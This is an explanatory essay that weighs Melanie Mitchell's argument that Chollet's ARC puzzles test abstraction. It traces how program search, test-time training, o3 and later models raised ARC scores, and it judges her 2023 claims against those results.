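# Melanie Mitchell's case that Chollet's ARC benchmark tests abstraction

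## What did Mitchell argue about ARC in 2023?

In early 2023 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, argued that the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) captures the ability to form abstract concepts and use them in new situations, which she considered the most important open problem in AI. ARC is a collection of 1,000 visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, published in 2019 as a test of machine intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Computer programs did badly at this for about five years.

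Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% on one of the test sets in December 2024, and *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, describes the original benchmark as nearly saturated. Whether those scores support or weaken Mitchell's argument depends on what she claimed, and people tend to make stronger claims about ARC than she did.

Mitchell came to ARC from the study of analogy. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), she was teaching high school mathematics in New York when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and persuaded its author, Douglas Hofstadter, to give her an internship. The two then spent six years on Copycat, a program that solved analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, for example, the obvious answer for pqrs is pqrt. For ppqqrrss, ppqqrrtt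 seems right, but reaching it requires adapting the rule to pairs of letters instead of single letters. Hofstadter called this kind of adaptation "conceptual slippage", and Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as necessary for real-world abstraction too. She told Quanta that she saw ARC as an analogy challenge of the same kind.

### How an ARC task works

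Each ARC puzzle, called a task, consists of a few demonstrations (usually three input grids shown with their correct output grids) and at least one test input, for which the solver must produce the output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts as correct only if its height, its width and every cell are right. ARC scores therefore rest on output accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a solver produces exactly the right grid.

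Mitchell set out her case in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, a post on her Substack newsletter. In one of its two sample tasks, the solver must colour the shapes scattered across a grid by type. Roughly, L-shaped objects become blue, U-shaped objects pink and h-shaped objects red. The solver has to treat connected cells as objects, then work out what the blue ones have in common. They share a shape but vary in size and position, and an L may lie on its side or appear in mirror image. The solver isn't told the name of this category, so it must form the category from a handful of examples and then recognise it in a new grid.

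That is how the task looks to a person. A program normally receives the grids as lists of integers from 0 to 9, one integer per colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, from the organisation that now runs the ARC competitions, gives this tiny example:

```
Demonstration 1     1 0   ->   1 1
                    0 0        1 1

Demonstration 2     0 0   ->   4 4
                    4 0        4 4

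Demonstration 3     0 0   ->   6 6
                    6 0        6 6

Test input          0 0   ->   8 8
                    0 8        8 8
```

Someone who sees this in colour, with 0 as a black background, will say that the one coloured cell spreads over the whole grid. The integers are only labels, and the guide notes that the choice of colour for each is arbitrary. But integers, unlike colours, have sizes, so "Fill the grid with the largest number in the input" also fits all three demonstrations. Both rules give the right answer on the test, so output accuracy doesn't distinguish them here. If the designer had written black as 9, only the rule about colours would still work.

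### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet designed ARC to go with a definition. In "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet (2019) separates intelligence from skill. Developers can "buy" a high level of skill at nearly any fixed task, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying enormous amounts of practice, so a high score on such a task reveals little about the system's own ability to generalise. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how hard the generalisation is. Schematically, each task contributes

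skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the total. Of two programs that reach the same level at the same task, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is the more intelligent. Not everybody accepts that this covers the whole of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, praises the definition but doubts that the sprawling everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, which it accepts as one manifestation of intelligence.

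Under this definition, a fair comparison between two systems, or between a system and a person, needs some control over what each brings to the test. Chollet tried to limit experience by giving every task its own logic and by keeping 200 of the 1,000 tasks hidden. Half of the hidden tasks now make up the private evaluation set, used to score competition entries, and the other half make up the semi-private set, used to test commercial models. The remaining 800 tasks are public, with 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation.

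For priors, he turned to developmental psychology. Elizabeth Spelke and others have argued that humans have certain basic notions innately or acquire them very early, and Spelke calls these core knowledge. They cover four areas:

- objects, which hold together, persist and affect each other on contact;
- small numbers, with comparisons such as "more" and "largest";
- simple geometry and topology, such as lines, symmetry and containment;
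- agents, which have goals and act on them.

Mitchell writes that Chollet assumed only the first three, but Chollet's own paper also lists goal-directedness as a prior that may help with some tasks without being strictly necessary. The task with the L, U and h shapes requires priors about objects and geometry. No ARC task requires a solver to know history or to read.

### From "on top of" to coloured grids

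Mitchell's argument begins with the phrase "on top of". A cat can sit on top of a television, and a person can be on top of a social hierarchy, be on top of their work, or sing at the top of their voice. She argues that people extend the spatial meaning to the other uses by analogy, mapping an arrangement in space onto rank, workload or loudness. She quotes the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who describes a concept as a competence for generating endless new ways of conceiving a category, and Hofstadter, who writes, "A concept is a package of analogies." If they are right, the evidence that someone has a concept is how far they can extend it, and one right answer in a familiar case is poor evidence.

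Mitchell next argued that AI systems couldn't do this and were brittle as a result. She had asked the image generators DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for a television on top of a cat, and neither got the arrangement right. ChatGPT and the older GPT-3 failed a question about which item ends up on top of a stack, though a reader later reported in the comments that GPT-4 passed. Mitchell connected such failures to the reliability of search engines, image recognition and robots.

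This is the weakest step in the argument. The failures Mitchell showed all involve the literal, spatial sense of "on top of". They suggest that the models handled a spatial relation unreliably, but don't show that the models couldn't extend the concept to hierarchies or voices. Her claim that a lack of abstraction causes brittleness is also a hypothesis, and its wording has varied. In the 2021 survey, she called the lack of abstraction and analogy "at least partly responsible" for brittleness, while the abstract of a talk she gave in 2022 calls the inability to abstract "a primary source" of it. An image generator might draw the cat on the television because its training data contains many more pictures of that arrangement, and the post has no evidence that would distinguish this explanation from hers.

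Mitchell gives ARC credit for being open-ended, for making its assumed knowledge explicit, and for offering only a few examples per task. The small number of examples mattered most to her because of what had happened with an older test, Raven's Progressive Matrices, which asks people to complete a pattern of geometric figures. Some deep learning systems had overtaken the average human on it, but Mitchell told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that they had found shortcuts instead of learning humanlike concepts, and had needed a large body of training examples to do so. She thought training on so many examples missed the point, since abstraction is what lets people manage with a few. In the earlier interview with Quanta Magazine, she had argued that ARC prevents such shortcuts because a solver cannot pick up "weird statistical correlations" from only two examples.

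That seems right about statistics, but a small number of demonstrations also leaves more rules that fit them. The largest-number rule above, for example, fits three demonstrations. The claim that ARC is "completely explicit" about prior knowledge also needs some qualification, which Mitchell's own group supplied a few months later. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), which introduced a set of simpler ARC-style tasks, describes the core knowledge that ARC requires as "enormously open-ended", since even deciding what counts as an object can depend on context. Chollet named the kinds of knowledge a solver needs, but he couldn't write out their contents. If he could have, a programmer might have coded them directly into a solver.

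Mitchell concluded, fairly modestly, that a system that could solve ARC problems "in general" would be a significant step towards one with humanlike abstraction in the real world. Solving them in general means more than scoring well on a hundred of them. Her argument infers competence (the general ability the test is meant to measure) from performance (a score on the test), which is valid only if the solver succeeds by abstracting. She doesn't state that condition outright in the post, but her treatment of the best program of the day depends on it.

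### The evidence from programs

That program won a competition that Chollet held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Entrants had the 800 public tasks, and 100 hidden tasks decided the result. An entry could give three answers for each test input and needed only one to be right. The winner solved about 21% of the hidden tasks, which Mitchell rounds to 20%. Two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, a report on a later competition by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024).

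According to Moskvichev and colleagues, the winning program's author wrote 142 grid operations by hand, including one that splits a grid into a background and connected coloured objects. For each task, the program searched for a chain of these operations that would turn every demonstration input into its output, then ran that chain on the test input. The runner-up worked in much the same way and solved 19% of the tasks. Together, the two programs solved about 31%.

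Mitchell thought the winning program showed little abstraction. A person had thought of all the concepts beforehand, and the program only searched for a combination that fitted. She added that even the people who wrote the best programs agreed that their approach was unlikely to generalise broadly to new tasks. She concluded from the 2020 result that ARC was still hard and that a program could earn a partial score without forming any concepts.

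Chollet and colleagues report that the 2020 entries pooled together would have solved 49% of the private set, and ARC Prize separately concludes that a large fraction of the original tasks are open to this sort of brute-force search. In her post, Mitchell mentions only the best single entry. The pooled figure is a bigger problem for her case, because methods that she did not regard as abstraction solved nearly half of the hidden tasks. It makes a middling ARC score hard to interpret, though it doesn't undermine her view that a general solver would be a real advance.

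Neural networks scored far below that level. No deep learning entry in 2020 scored above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation set when researchers gave it the tasks directly. Mitchell also tested language models herself, using the easier of her two sample tasks. She described its demonstrations and test input in English and gave the description to ChatGPT and GPT-3. Both got it wrong. She pointed out that such a description helps the model, because the person writing it does part of the task by choosing what to mention. Still, she tried only one task in one wording, and she offered the result as an example of how badly language models handle spatial reasoning.

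Mitchell also said she didn't test language models on the grids because ARC tasks are visual and so don't suit a model that only reads text. In hindsight, this is the weakest part of the post. The files contain integers, which a language model can read as text, and within three months her own group was giving ARC-style grids to GPT-4 in that form. Chollet never thought the format was the main obstacle. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that the grids are small and easy to flatten into sequences, and that language models struggled because each task was unfamiliar.

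### Claims that Mitchell did not make

The point about unfamiliarity is part of Chollet's argument that hidden tasks with a new logic each time defeat memorisation, though readers may well take that argument for Mitchell's. Her post makes a narrower point about the quantity of data, remarking that 800 tasks are "not nearly enough for even a small neural network to train on". Chollet told Patel that language models are a vast memory that interpolates between stored patterns. He described ARC as a test "designed to be resistant to memorization", since each puzzle would be new even to someone who had memorised the whole internet. But he acknowledged that a developer might train a model on millions of similar puzzles and count on some overlap with the test, and that ARC might have flaws that let this work. Retellings tend to omit this caveat. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has told developers without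 qualification that scale and memorisation can't solve ARC tasks.

Mitchell did not claim that a machine that solved ARC would have general intelligence. Chollet and ARC Prize have come closer to saying so. On 1 March 2023, the day Mitchell's post appeared, Chollet (2023) praised it on Twitter, in a message reproduced by the link aggregator Upcarta, and called ARC "the kind of meter" by which to measure AI's progress towards generality. ARC Prize later advertised ARC as the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. When the competition's organisers renamed the corpus ARC-AGI in 2024, Mitchell objected to the name in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. She wrote that she didn't think solving ARC was necessarily "the golden ticket" to artificial general intelligence, whatever that might be.

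In her post, Mitchell wrote that larger language models might do better on the tasks, and that models that handle images as well as text might eventually succeed, "but I remain skeptical". She was blunter in an interview with Communications of the ACM, saying that people often told her GPT-type models would manage ARC very soon and that she was "pretty convinced that they will not". Yet in the same interview she rejected the description of these models as mere "stochastic parrots", because she had seen GPT-3 solve some letter-string analogies and pick up, imperfectly, the idea of one letter succeeding another. She thought that artificial neural networks would have to work with something like symbols before they could abstract as people do, and that nobody yet knew how to build that. She didn't doubt neural networks in general, since brains are large neural networks too.

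## How did AI systems raise their ARC scores before o3, and why was Mitchell unconvinced?

Mitchell's own group ran one of the first tests of whether success on ARC-style tasks reflects a grasp of concepts. As the largest-number rule showed, a correct grid doesn't reveal which rule the solver followed, so testing for a concept requires many tasks that use it in different ways. Chollet didn't organise his tasks like that, so the group built ConceptARC (Moskvichev et al., 2023).

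ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, among them "inside and outside", "copy" and "extend to boundary". For each concept, the group wrote ten tasks by hand, with three test inputs per task, for a total of 160 tasks and 480 test inputs, though later papers often refer to 480 tasks. Under "same and different", one task keeps only the objects that share a shape, and another keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the output contains both halves if they match but only the left half if they don't. Someone who understands sameness should be able to solve all three, but a trick for matching shapes probably won't help with the divided grid. The group also made the tasks easier than Chollet's, since a test that every program fails can't be used to measure progress.

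People averaged 91% on the test inputs, with three guesses at each. The winning program from the 2020 Kaggle contest scored 52%, well above its 21% on the hidden ARC tasks, and GPT-4 scored 25%. People's scores on individual concepts ranged from 83% on "order" to 97% on "clean up". When they got a task wrong, they had often understood the rule but made a slip in applying it, such as copying an object to the right place but deleting the original. The Kaggle program's scores varied much more, with 77% on "extend to boundary" and 23% on "copy".

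The human score of 91% is slightly inflated, because the group excluded 67 of its 482 participants for giving nonsensical explanations or failing very easy tasks. It also depends on allowing three guesses. A later study from Mitchell's group, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), counts only one guess, so its human scores aren't comparable. Neither the exclusions nor the extra guesses come close to explaining a gap of 39 percentage points.

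The 77% is a bigger problem for the design. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that a solver which gets most or all of a concept's tasks right probably has a rich understanding of that concept. Yet the Kaggle program got 77% of the "extend to boundary" inputs right by chaining grid operations that its author wrote by hand, and the group says the program was not built to capture concepts. So we need to know something about how a solver works before we can treat even a fairly good score across ten varied tasks as evidence of abstraction.

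### Better prompts, images and altered alphabets

GPT-4 had received the grids as rows of integers with very little explanation, while the human participants saw coloured pictures. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) addressed both complaints in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions and a solved example, and gave pictures of the grids to GPT-4V, which accepts images. To save money, they tested GPT-4V on only 48 very simple tasks, three per concept.

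| Solver | 480 test inputs | 48 simplest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 95% |
| 2020 Kaggle winner | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-4, short prompt | 25% | not tested |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 33% | 69% |
| GPT-4V, images | not tested | 23–25% |

The better prompt helped, but GPT-4 still scored far below both people and the Kaggle program. GPT-4V did even worse when given the tasks as images. Mitchell and colleagues took the results as evidence that GPT-4 couldn't robustly form abstractions. That is reasonable for the text scores, but the image scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4V couldn't reliably transcribe a grid it had just been shown, and a model that misreads the demonstrations will fail however well it can abstract.

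Memorisation was another worry, and ConceptARC wasn't designed to isolate it. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and three GPT models letter-string analogies in made-up alphabets, with some letters reordered or replaced by symbols. On simple problems people did about as well as before, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, as expected if they had relied on familiar sequences. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, responded to an earlier report of this work by arguing that the models had trouble counting through an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 matched people when it could write and run code to look up letter positions. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given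 one, which weakens the counting explanation but doesn't rule it out, since an analogy may require several such steps at once.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered $500,000 for a program that scored 85% on the private evaluation set. Entries had to finish within 12 hours and run without internet access, which excluded commercial models such as GPT-4o. The best score on that set was then about 33%.

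Within a week, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method that used GPT-4o anyway. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes four steps for each task:

1. GPT-4o receives the grids as images and as several kinds of text, including lists of connected shapes and of the cells that change between input and output. The prompt also contains worked examples of reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand, and runs to about 30,000 tokens (word fragments).
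2. GPT-4o writes about 5,000 Python programs, each an attempt to state the rule as code. The computer runs them all on the demonstration inputs.
3. Greenblatt's software picks the 12 wrong programs whose outputs come closest to the correct grids. It shows GPT-4o where each one went wrong, and GPT-4o writes about 3,000 revisions.
4. The programs that reproduce every demonstration vote on the test input, and the three most popular grids become the answers.

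This method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of five points. Without the revisions in the third step, the score was 37%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without them would have taken about 100,000 programs per task. Each doubling of the number of programs added roughly three percentage points.

The claim of "SoTA" (state of the art) in Greenblatt's title was wrong. Readers pointed out that the program with the best private score had already scored a little over 50% on the easier public set. Greenblatt replied that he wouldn't have made the claim had he known. The public tasks may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. But ARC Prize reported that a version of his method that generated 2,048 programs per task later scored 43% on the semi-private set, while GPT-4o scored 5% when asked for the answer directly. Leaked answers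 therefore can't account for most of the gain.

### MindsAI's training on each new task

A team called MindsAI had built the program that already held the private record, and it worked differently. Mitchell, writing before the team had published its method, believed that its model generated programs. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) explain that the model outputs the answer grid directly, because they found that writing correct code for a rule was harder than applying the rule.

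They began with LongT5, a language model much smaller than GPT-4o, and trained it further on many ARC-like tasks. ARC's 400 training tasks are far too few for this, so they used software to generate more, partly by applying randomly chosen operations to grids. This stage made the model generally familiar with ARC.

The unusual step was to train the model on each new task before it answered. If a task has three demonstrations, the software sets one aside as a test input, which creates a smaller practice task with a known answer. It then makes many versions of that practice task by swapping colours, rotating or flipping the grids and changing the order of the demonstrations. The model trains briefly on these versions, which adjusts its weights to suit this one task. It then attempts the real test input in several rotated and flipped versions. The software turns the answers back to the original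 orientation and selects the most common grid.

Cole and Osman measured what each stage contributed on the private set. Their main language model scored 5% when it answered directly, 13% with the voting, and 39% when it also trained on each new task's demonstrations. Further training and tuning raised the score to 58% by their account, and 55.5% in the official competition report by Chollet and colleagues. Another entry reached 53.5%, but nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

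In 2023 Mitchell doubted that GPT-type models would do well on ARC, but by late 2024 systems built around language models had scored above 50% on the private set. Her doubts about the models alone held up better, since GPT-4o and the MindsAI model each scored about 5% without the added techniques.

### The assumptions that made ARC worthwhile

In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (December 2024), Mitchell wrote that the year's results had surprised her and left her "a bit disappointed". She had valued ARC on three assumptions, which she traced to Chollet's 2019 paper: a solver should need little or no training on ARC itself, learn each task from only the few demonstrations provided, and use modest computation. She thought the 2024 methods violated all three. She called this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that large amounts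 of data and computation do more for AI than built-in human knowledge.

MindsAI clearly broke the assumption about training, and Chollet's definition of intelligence supports Mitchell here, since it gives less credit for a score that took more practice. Still, "little or no training" is stricter than the benchmark's own rules. Chollet published 400 tasks for training, and a program has to get its core knowledge from somewhere. Cole and Osman argue that their generated tasks taught the model this knowledge, along with habits such as checking a hypothesis against every demonstration, and didn't give it solutions to memorise. The private tasks were new to the model, which supports their claim about memorisation. But people can pick up such habits without seeing thousands of grid puzzles, so the objection about efficiency still holds. Greenblatt did no training, though the model he used, GPT-4o,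 had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code.

It is less clear whether MindsAI's method breaks the assumption about few demonstrations. Mitchell counts the system's practice versions as extra examples, and the model did need many of them. But they contain no new information about the rule, because they are the same two or three demonstrations turned around and recoloured, and any solver could derive them from the task. The software adds the knowledge that a rule still holds after such changes if they apply to the whole task. The method seems to me to learn slowly from few examples, which is a real difference from people but not the same as being given more examples. Greenblatt's method doesn't break this assumption, because GPT-4o saw only the original demonstrations of each new task.

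Both methods broke the assumption about computation. Greenblatt estimated that he had used over 1,000 times as much computation per task as earlier work on ARC, and he spent about $40,000 on the project. MindsAI stayed within the contest's limits, but training a network afresh for every puzzle still takes a lot of computation for a small grid. However, this assumption has the weakest basis in Chollet's definition, because the formula has no term for how long a system computes. Mitchell says only that Chollet "mentions" we might want systems to economise on computation. She therefore needs another argument that heavy search is a fault.

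### Search and abstraction

Mitchell had explained her doubts that summer in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, using chess as a comparison. Chess programs get much of their strength from looking ahead through vast numbers of moves. Good human players look at far fewer because they recognise what kind of position they are in and how to play it. "The better one is at abstraction, the less search one has to do," she wrote. Greenblatt's method of using thousands of programs seemed to her similar to how machines play chess, and it wasn't clear to her that it did any abstraction. She also objected to the amount of human work in the prompts.

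Her principle is plausible, but a solver that searches may still be abstracting. People try out hypotheses too. In one task that Cole and Osman describe, the answer is the colour of the one line that doesn't cross any other. A person may first guess that the thinnest line matters, find a demonstration that contradicts this, and look at the grids again. That wrong guess wouldn't mean the person had failed to abstract. The number of wrong guesses does matter as evidence, though, and making several thousand counts against a solver.

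Greenblatt disputed Chollet's claim that language models don't learn anything new when they answer. He argued that scoring 50% on unfamiliar tasks must take at least a little learning about each task. Choosing among some 6,000 programs couldn't explain the score by itself, he reasoned, because 6,000 random Python programs would be useless. GPT-4o must have learned something from the demonstrations, even if much less competently than a person would. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog added that people consciously consider fewer candidates, but called this "a difference in degree rather than in kind". A later version of the method reached 36% with only about 256 programs per task.

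It is a good answer to the charge of brute force, which would mean trying programs more or less blindly, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o found the abstractions Chollet had in mind. A program can reproduce every demonstration using a rule the task's designer didn't intend, and the vote counts grids regardless of the rules that produced them. Part of the abstraction was also Greenblatt's. He estimated that his first prompt would have needed around 43,000 programs to match what his best one achieved with about 4,000. Better understanding replaced search, as Mitchell's principle predicts, but much of the improvement came from Greenblatt working out how to describe the grids. When a commenter said that the cleverness was his and not the model's, he answered, "Certainly some credit goes to me and some to GPT4o."

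Search's dependence on ARC's demonstrations is a better reason to worry about it than the amount of computing it takes. It works on ARC because a computer can quickly check thousands of candidate rules exactly against the demonstrations that come with each task. Someone deciding whether a new situation at work resembles an old one has no such check. A method that proposes mostly wrong rules and uses the demonstrations to eliminate them may therefore do well on ARC but be of little use for the everyday abstraction that first interested Mitchell. She raised this doubt about MindsAI as well, calling it an open question whether success by such means would be relevant to abstraction in the real world.

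The prize money made her more uneasy. She cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it, and warned that people pursuing the top score can lose sight of what it was meant to measure. Keeping the tasks hidden guards against memorised answers, but not against methods that work only on grid puzzles. She suggested replacing the fixed set of 100 private tasks with one that keeps changing. This would make it harder to tune a program to the test, though a program that could solve only grid puzzles could still win. Greenblatt shared some of this concern. After working for six days to raise the score, he wrote that such effort could greatly improve results on ARC "in a way that might not transfer to more important and realistic tasks".

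## Did o3's score refute Mitchell's case?

On 20 December 2024, six months after Greenblatt's post, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 87.5% on ARC's semi-private evaluation set. o3 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to generate intermediate text (a "chain of thought") before it answers. The result went against Mitchell's forecast about language models, but it didn't settle what a high ARC score means, and people still argue about that part of her case.

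ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs. In each, o3 attempted every task multiple times and, as Mitchell understood it, submitted its most common answer. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation.

o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the larger run gained its 12 points by voting over many more attempts, not by reasoning for longer. The smaller run is more impressive because it used only six attempts, whereas Greenblatt needed about 8,000 programs per task to reach 50% on easier tasks, and Mitchell's principle was that better abstraction requires less search. However, o3 could still have tried and discarded many ideas within each attempt.

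OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. The benchmark allows that, but ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training helped. The runs were also expensive. Mitchell reported about $20 per task for the smaller one. ARC Prize has since repriced the runs twice, using OpenAI's prices for other models, and now estimates $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

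### Was o3 better than people?

Whether o3 outscored people depends on which people and which tasks are compared. The usual human figure of 84% comes from a 2021 New York University study that gave 40 of the easier training tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mitchell had warned in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that this figure probably overestimates how well people would do on the harder sets. o3's score of 87.5% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about three points, so its 3.5-point lead wouldn't mean much even if the tasks were the same.

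Another study put average human accuracy on the public evaluation set at about 64%. o3 scored well above that, with 82.8% and, in a larger run, 91.5%, though the tasks had been online for five years. But the two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. Calling o3 "above human" is therefore fair if it means above the average online participant, but not above what a capable person can do. In the larger run, o3 also failed about 9% of the public tasks, which ARC Prize described as straightforward for people.

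### Chollet's verdict and Mitchell's reply

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In his view, earlier GPT models stored millions of small programs and fetched whichever one matched the prompt, so they failed when none fitted. He thought o3 could combine stored pieces into a new program for a new task, and that GPT-4 could not have reached the same score with any amount of extra computation. He also said o3 was not artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

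Mitchell replied the next day in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. She called o3's performance "quite amazing" but objected to its cost. She had written on Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". In her reply she withdrew the term "brute force", because a trained language model generates each chain of thought and so guides the search, and she thought "heuristic search" seemed closer. This concession was more than a change of wording, since whatever guides a search well may itself involve abstraction.

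Mitchell most wanted to know whether o3 had used abstractions that would work elsewhere. She gave the example of a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. The network got very high scores, but it played much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. This suggested that it had learned to link particular arrangements of pixels to actions and had no concept of a paddle.

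The example shows that a brittle method can get a high score, but o3 had passed a harder test than the Breakout network had. The network played the same game it had practised, whereas each semi-private task had its own rule, so o3 had already coped with more variation than a raised paddle. But all the tasks were still small coloured grids, and the score didn't show whether o3 could use the same concepts in any other setting.

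Knowing how o3 worked might have helped, but OpenAI had published very little about it. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while a second model judged them, much as game-playing programs search through moves. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was misguided and that o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model". In that case, a single model would write out its text with no separate search, apart from the repeated attempts and the vote.

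Mitchell didn't know which of them was right, but the answer affects how well her own forecast held up. In a footnote, she said "model" was a misnomer for o3, which was a system that included a language model. A reader replied that OpenAI itself described o3 as just a model. If o3 is just a model, it counts directly against her forecast.

She ended the post by suggesting a better benchmark, with more than 100 private tasks and either stricter limits on time and cost or separate categories for different amounts of computation. It would also measure how well a solver generalises to variations on a task, to other tasks that use the same concept, and to the same concept in a different domain.

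### Scores since o3

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard. The released o3 was a different model, with less computation available and extra tuning for chat. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, so the drop doesn't prove that the December score depended on training with ARC tasks.

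o3's result on ARC-AGI-2 gave Mitchell's doubts better support. ARC Prize introduced this second set of grid tasks in March 2025, with rules that combine several steps or require the solver to interpret symbols. People could solve the tasks, but o3 scored under 3%. It couldn't yet solve puzzles of this kind in general, whatever it had learned from the original ARC.

Models released after o3 could solve many ARC-AGI-2 tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Ten entries in that list share the top score of 98.5% on the original ARC, so that benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

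The objection about computation has weakened too, because two years after o3, a high score on harder tasks no longer required thousands of dollars per puzzle. The rules of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* require entries to stay within Kaggle's computing limits. The best private score in 2025 was 24%, at 20 cents per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%, and that all the winning programs can run offline.

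In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out by acting. Claude Opus 4.6 led an early ranking with 0.50%, according to R&D World. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed some of the company's low scores to the test software. One setting let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed long histories.

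ARC Prize now reports results with both its standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and an adapter that uses OpenAI's settings. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best standard run scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000. The best adapter run scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000.

| Model | ARC | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
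| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts (Dec 2024) | 87.5% | – | – | – |
| Released o3, medium effort (Apr 2025) | 53% | 2.9% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov 2026) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency matters more here than its score. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Chollet defines intelligence partly by how little experience a system needs to learn, and Mitchell valued ARC for the same reason, so the move count is evidence on a point they both care about. But it reflects only experience within the game, not what the model learned in training. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and goals.

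Training data is also the reason to be careful about the grid scores. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a task, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's usual colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. It believes models are overfitting to both sets of grid tasks, possibly by accident, because the private tasks resemble the public ones, but it couldn't say how much this helps them. So a model may be familiar with the format and typical rules of even the hidden tasks.

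### Mitchell's 2023 claims, judged separately

Mitchell's forecast that GPT-type models would not manage ARC failed. She could reply that o3 was specially trained to reason, and Chollet agrees that larger versions of the older models wouldn't have been enough. But that reply depends heavily on a narrow reading of "GPT-type". Reasoning models are still large language models that write text one token at a time, and Mitchell had doubted in her post that even future models would succeed.

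Her remark that 800 tasks were too few to train even a small neural network now looks wrong as well. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which drafts an answer and improves it in up to 16 rounds, has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). ARC Prize reports that it scored 45% on the original ARC and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that reached a similar score on the public evaluation set after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It learned from the training tasks and the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks, with the test answers hidden. Hu and colleagues also trained a network from scratch for *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*, treating the grids as images.

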